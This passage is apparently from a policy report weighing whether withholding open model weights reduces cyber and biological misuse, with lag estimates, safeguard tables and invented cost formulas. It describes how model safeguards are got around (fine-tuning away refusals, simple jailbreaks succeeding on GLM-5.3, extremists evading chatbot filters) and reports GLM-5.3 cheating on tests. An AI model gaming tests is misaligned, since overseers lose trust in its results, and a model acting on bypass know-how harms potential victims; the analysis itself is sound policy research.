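The fair comparison for safeguards on open weights is with those on closed models, which are also imperfect. Rathi and Radford note that people get around the filters on closed models with few resources, and O'Brien and colleagues don't expect such filters to stop every attack. In OpenAI's cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it. At that rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

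The host of a closed model can notice the first nine attempts and ban the account. It can also fix the vulnerability, as Anthropic did with Fable in June. If the weights were public, the same bypass would keep working on every copy.

The host of a closed model can fix only the bypasses it knows about, and a patient attacker may spread requests over many accounts to avoid detection. The best closed models are also more capable than open-weight models, so a single successful bypass may help an attacker more than unlimited use of a weaker open-weight model. A closed model's safeguards should therefore count in its favor only while its host keeps monitoring and repairing them.

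### Which safeguards could lower a model's tier

A safeguard should lower a model's tier only if it would still work against the attackers that reviewers are worried about.

| Safeguard | What an attacker needs to get around it | Credit towards a lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Filters published with the weights | Nothing, since users can run the model without them | None |
| Trained refusals | A little further training, or a copy that someone else has altered | None |
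| Tamper-resistant training | Further training with well-chosen data | None yet |
| Filtered data in a general-purpose model | The missing material and some computing | Some, if the material is scarce |
| Filtered viral data in a protein model | Mostly public data and, so far, under $80 | None |
| A host's filters, monitoring and bans | A bypass that the host hasn't found | Yes, while the weights stay private |

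A safeguard that gets no credit in the review can still be worth having against careless or unskilled users, but reviewers should assign the tier as if it weren't there.

The fairest way to decide whether a developer gets credit for filtering data is to test the model. Reviewers would give a skilled team the weights, a realistic budget and whatever relevant material an attacker could plausibly collect. The team would try fine-tuning the model, supplying it with text, and doing both together. If the model stayed below the threshold, it would go in the lower tier. The margin should be wide, because attacks will improve over the years and the developer can't add protections to weights that people have already downloaded.

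Filtering is most promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is a fairly small part of what a useful model needs to know. It looks much less promising for cyber, because models seem to pick up hacking skills from programming in general, and a developer can't remove programming from a model meant for writing software. Good filtering might therefore justify a lower tier for biology but not for cyber.

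## Whether holding weights back reduces misuse

No study has compared misuse with and without a restriction on releasing weights. The indirect evidence covers how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, which models offenders have used, and what happened while Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. It suggests that keeping a leading model's weights private gives defenders a few months before attackers can download a similar model. How many attacks this prevents is much less certain, mainly because nobody knows how many attackers would succeed with another model instead.

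### The open-weight lag

UK AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same hacking tests. It then looks for an older closed model that did about as well as the open one and counts the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the results behind its July 2026 estimate of four to seven months. Each model made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at attacking The Last Ones, a simulated company network.

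| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with the closest result | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 |

The estimate is for the best open-weight model, and others can be much further behind. On the network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when new. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

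For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the same institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. Models now improve faster, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

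Other groups get similar figures for how far open-weight models lag in hacking. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In October, the research group Epoch AI put Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

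Estimates of how far open models lag can differ by several months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers tune their models to tests they can see. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, while Mythos 5, which is only two months older, scored 83.8%. On a test of writing code to exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Some scores may also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had broken instructions in some of its tests, though the model also completed multi-stage attacks.

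The newest result, from December 8, is in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months later, in November. UK AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while the abilities of models that anyone can download had grown. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

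In June, the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 because it was worried about foreign access to the model. By November, a foreign intelligence service could download a model that did about as well in these tests.

### How much time a refusal would gain

The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly how much sooner an ability would become downloadable if a leading closed developer published its weights. Stopping an open-weight developer from publishing would usually cause a shorter delay, because another open-weight developer may be close behind.

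Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August, and in September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so blocking GLM-5.3 would have gained about three months at most, assuming Moonshot kept to the same schedule. A regulator that could stop only American companies would have gained nothing, since Z.AI and Moonshot are both Chinese.

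Refusing to release a model's weights could gain more time if it also slowed other open-weight developers, who learn from each other's published models and can train on their outputs. Nobody has measured this effect.

### Which models offenders use

Many terrorists seem to use ordinary chatbots. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* analyses twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. It also cites interviews with Boko Haram militants, who said they used AI "a lot" and could easily get around the chatbots' safeguards. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, the interviewer, Juelich (2026), writes that former members of the group told her they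 began using AI years ago.

Tests of closed models help explain why terrorists wouldn't need open weights for this kind of planning. Juelich reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave viable plans for terrorist attacks to investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five AI models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. Withholding weights would do little to stop attackers who can get what they want from a closed model.

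Holding weights back could matter more for the attacks that a tiered review is meant to prevent, because the hosts of closed models guard more carefully against those. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting past models' safeguards in simulated cyberattacks. These worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic ran the study and benefits if customers think its rivals' models are unsafe. But in UK AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any hacking tasks.

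Cyber criminals use both open-weight and closed models, according to the NCSC's November warning. Anthropic's two reports from 2025 describe only attackers who used Claude, because Anthropic can't see what people do with downloaded models.

This difference in visibility could badly distort the public record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 offenders use closed models and 50 use open-weight ones, and that developers and police detect 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. The public would hear of ten cases with closed models and one with an open-weight model, and might conclude that 91% of offenders use closed models when the true figure is 50%.

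Expert predictions are a poor substitute for better records of misuse. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms, a prediction that covers both open and closed models. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes a growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious groups and says policy has not kept up. The Belfer Center study of a possible first major AI-enabled terrorist attack examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one. It ends with nine predictions that a real attack could prove wrong, which makes it more useful than a general warning, but it doesn't show how many offenders depend on open weights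 today.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

The closest thing to an experiment began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to about 50 organisations instead of the public. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI also noted a spike in newly disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos, which it took as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. But defenders still have to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and attackers might never have discovered some of the 10,000.

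How long the head start lasted depends on what counts as a comparable model:

| When | What happened | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on expert hacking tasks | Less than a month |
| August | Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable | About 4 months |
| November | Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Mythos 5 | About 7 months |

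According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, so Anthropic wasn't the only company with such a model for long. Attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use GPT-5.5 in this way, so the later dates matter more for them.

The August date is debatable. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models similar to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", with GLM-5.3 as their example. But Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. By that estimate, GLM-5.3 in August was level with the closed models of January or February and had not caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced later. A reasonable estimate is that the limited release gave defenders four to seven months before attackers could download a model as good.

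It is harder to tell whether the restriction reduced misuse. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, soon after GLM-5.3's weights came out, as one would expect if the restriction had been holding attackers back. But those attackers exploited known weaknesses, so they probably weren't waiting for a model as good as Mythos. Many other things also changed over those months, and no one can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

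The episode is also weak evidence about the effect of a ban on publishing weights, because Anthropic restricted access to a hosted model whose weights it was never going to publish.

### A calculation of misuse avoided

A simple formula shows what a regulator would need to know before refusing to let a developer publish a model:

Attacks avoided = attacks per month × share that need open weights × share of those that can't switch × months of delay

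The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people would carry out 100 serious cyber attacks a month with the new model if its developer published the weights. In 60 of these, the attackers could use a closed model instead. The other 40 need open weights because a host would block them. In three quarters of those 40, the attackers could still succeed with an older open-weight model, which leaves 10 attacks a month that depend on the new model. If another developer publishes an equally good model five months later, withholding the weights prevents 50 attacks.

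The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until another developer publishes an equal model | 5 | 3 to 7 | 30 to 70 |
| Share of attacks that need open weights | 40% | 10% to 80% | About 13 to 100 |
| Share of those attackers who can switch | 75% | 95% to 25% | 10 to 150 |

Doubling either the delay or the share of attacks that need open weights would double the number of attacks avoided. The ability to switch matters most because it is so uncertain. Refusing publication avoids few attacks if 95% of the attackers can switch, and 15 times as many if only 25% can. The delay matters least because researchers have measured the lag fairly well, unless an equally capable open-weight model is already available. In that case the delay is zero and the refusal avoids no attacks.

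Researchers could get better evidence about switching by giving one group the new model and another the best existing open-weight model, then comparing how many people in each group complete a harmless stand-in for an attack. A small difference would mean that most attackers could switch without losing much. Assessing marginal risk requires the same comparison, and regulators would learn more from it than from another estimate of the lag.

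The formula also counts every attack that doesn't happen during the delay as prevented, but some attackers would wait. If 30 of the 50 attacks went ahead as soon as the equal model came out, the refusal would have prevented 20 attacks and postponed 30. Postponing an attack is still useful if the target installs a fix in the meantime.

### What defenders and researchers lose

Withholding a model's weights also keeps them from people who would use them well. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, which requires access to a model's inner workings. Researchers can often do such work on an older open-weight model, but not when they are studying an ability that only the newest models have.

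Cost matters to defenders too. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, a hospital or small software company could run 1,000 similar checks for $280 instead of $12,500. Attackers would save just as much, but a ransomware gang is more likely than a volunteer software project to be able to afford the higher price.

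Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* called this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who could set up GLM-5.2 during a break-in and most hospitals don't.

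The same formula can estimate what defenders lose. Suppose 2,000 organisations would use the new model to protect themselves, and 95% of them could use an existing model just as well. The refusal leaves the other 100 without a good alternative for five months. It prevents 50 attacks, so it would do more harm than good if the model would have saved more than 50 of those 100 organisations from an equally serious attack.

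If most people can easily switch to another model, withholding a model's weights does little good and little harm. Withholding them is most harmful when attackers can switch but defenders can't. This may sometimes happen, because criminals can buy stolen access to closed models, while a law-abiding security team has to accept a host's refusals. Closed developers could reduce this harm by approving defenders for less restricted versions of their models before an emergency.

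### Whether a delay is worth more in biology or in cyber

Delaying the release of a model's weights can reduce harm because attackers have to do without the model for a while and defenders have time to prepare. With a short delay, most of the benefit in biology would come from attackers not having the model, while in cyber it would come mostly from defenders' preparation.

In another invented example, publishing a model creates a 1% chance per year that someone uses it to start an epidemic that kills a million people. A five-month delay removes about 0.4 percentage points of that risk, or roughly 4,200 expected deaths, even if defenders do nothing with the time. If the chance is 100 times smaller, the delay prevents about 42 expected deaths, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

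The bigger problem in biology is that a five-month delay is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the risk returns in full when another developer publishes an equal model. Five months might be long enough for a government to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, if officials had already written the rules. Withholding weights for biological reasons is therefore most useful when it can last for years, which would require the leading developers in both the United States and China to hold back similar models.

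Withholding the weights of general-purpose models would not cover specialised biological AI tools, whose developers often publish the weights. Bengio and colleagues reported that 23% of the best-performing tools of this kind have a high potential for misuse. The length of the delay is also less certain in biology than in cyber. SecureBio's figure of around four months is for overall capability, and UK AISI warns against applying its cyber estimate to other fields.

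In cyber, the extra time gained by holding weights back helps only if fixes reach users before attackers can learn from them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes experiments on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the finished update. The AI model GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws they repaired and build working attacks on six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a user who opened a malicious page.

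Giving defenders early access can create a new danger. If they find thousands of flaws and publish the fixes, but updates follow slowly, anyone with a good open-weight model can use the fixes as a guide to the flaws. Software makers should keep security fixes private until the update is ready to send, or at least send it within hours of publishing the fix. Developers of the strongest models could help by giving early access to the people who distribute updates as well as to those who find flaws.

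Governments have not always used the time well. On June 22, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models capable of dramatically accelerating cyber threats were only months away. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. GLM-5.3's weights came out about two months after the warning.
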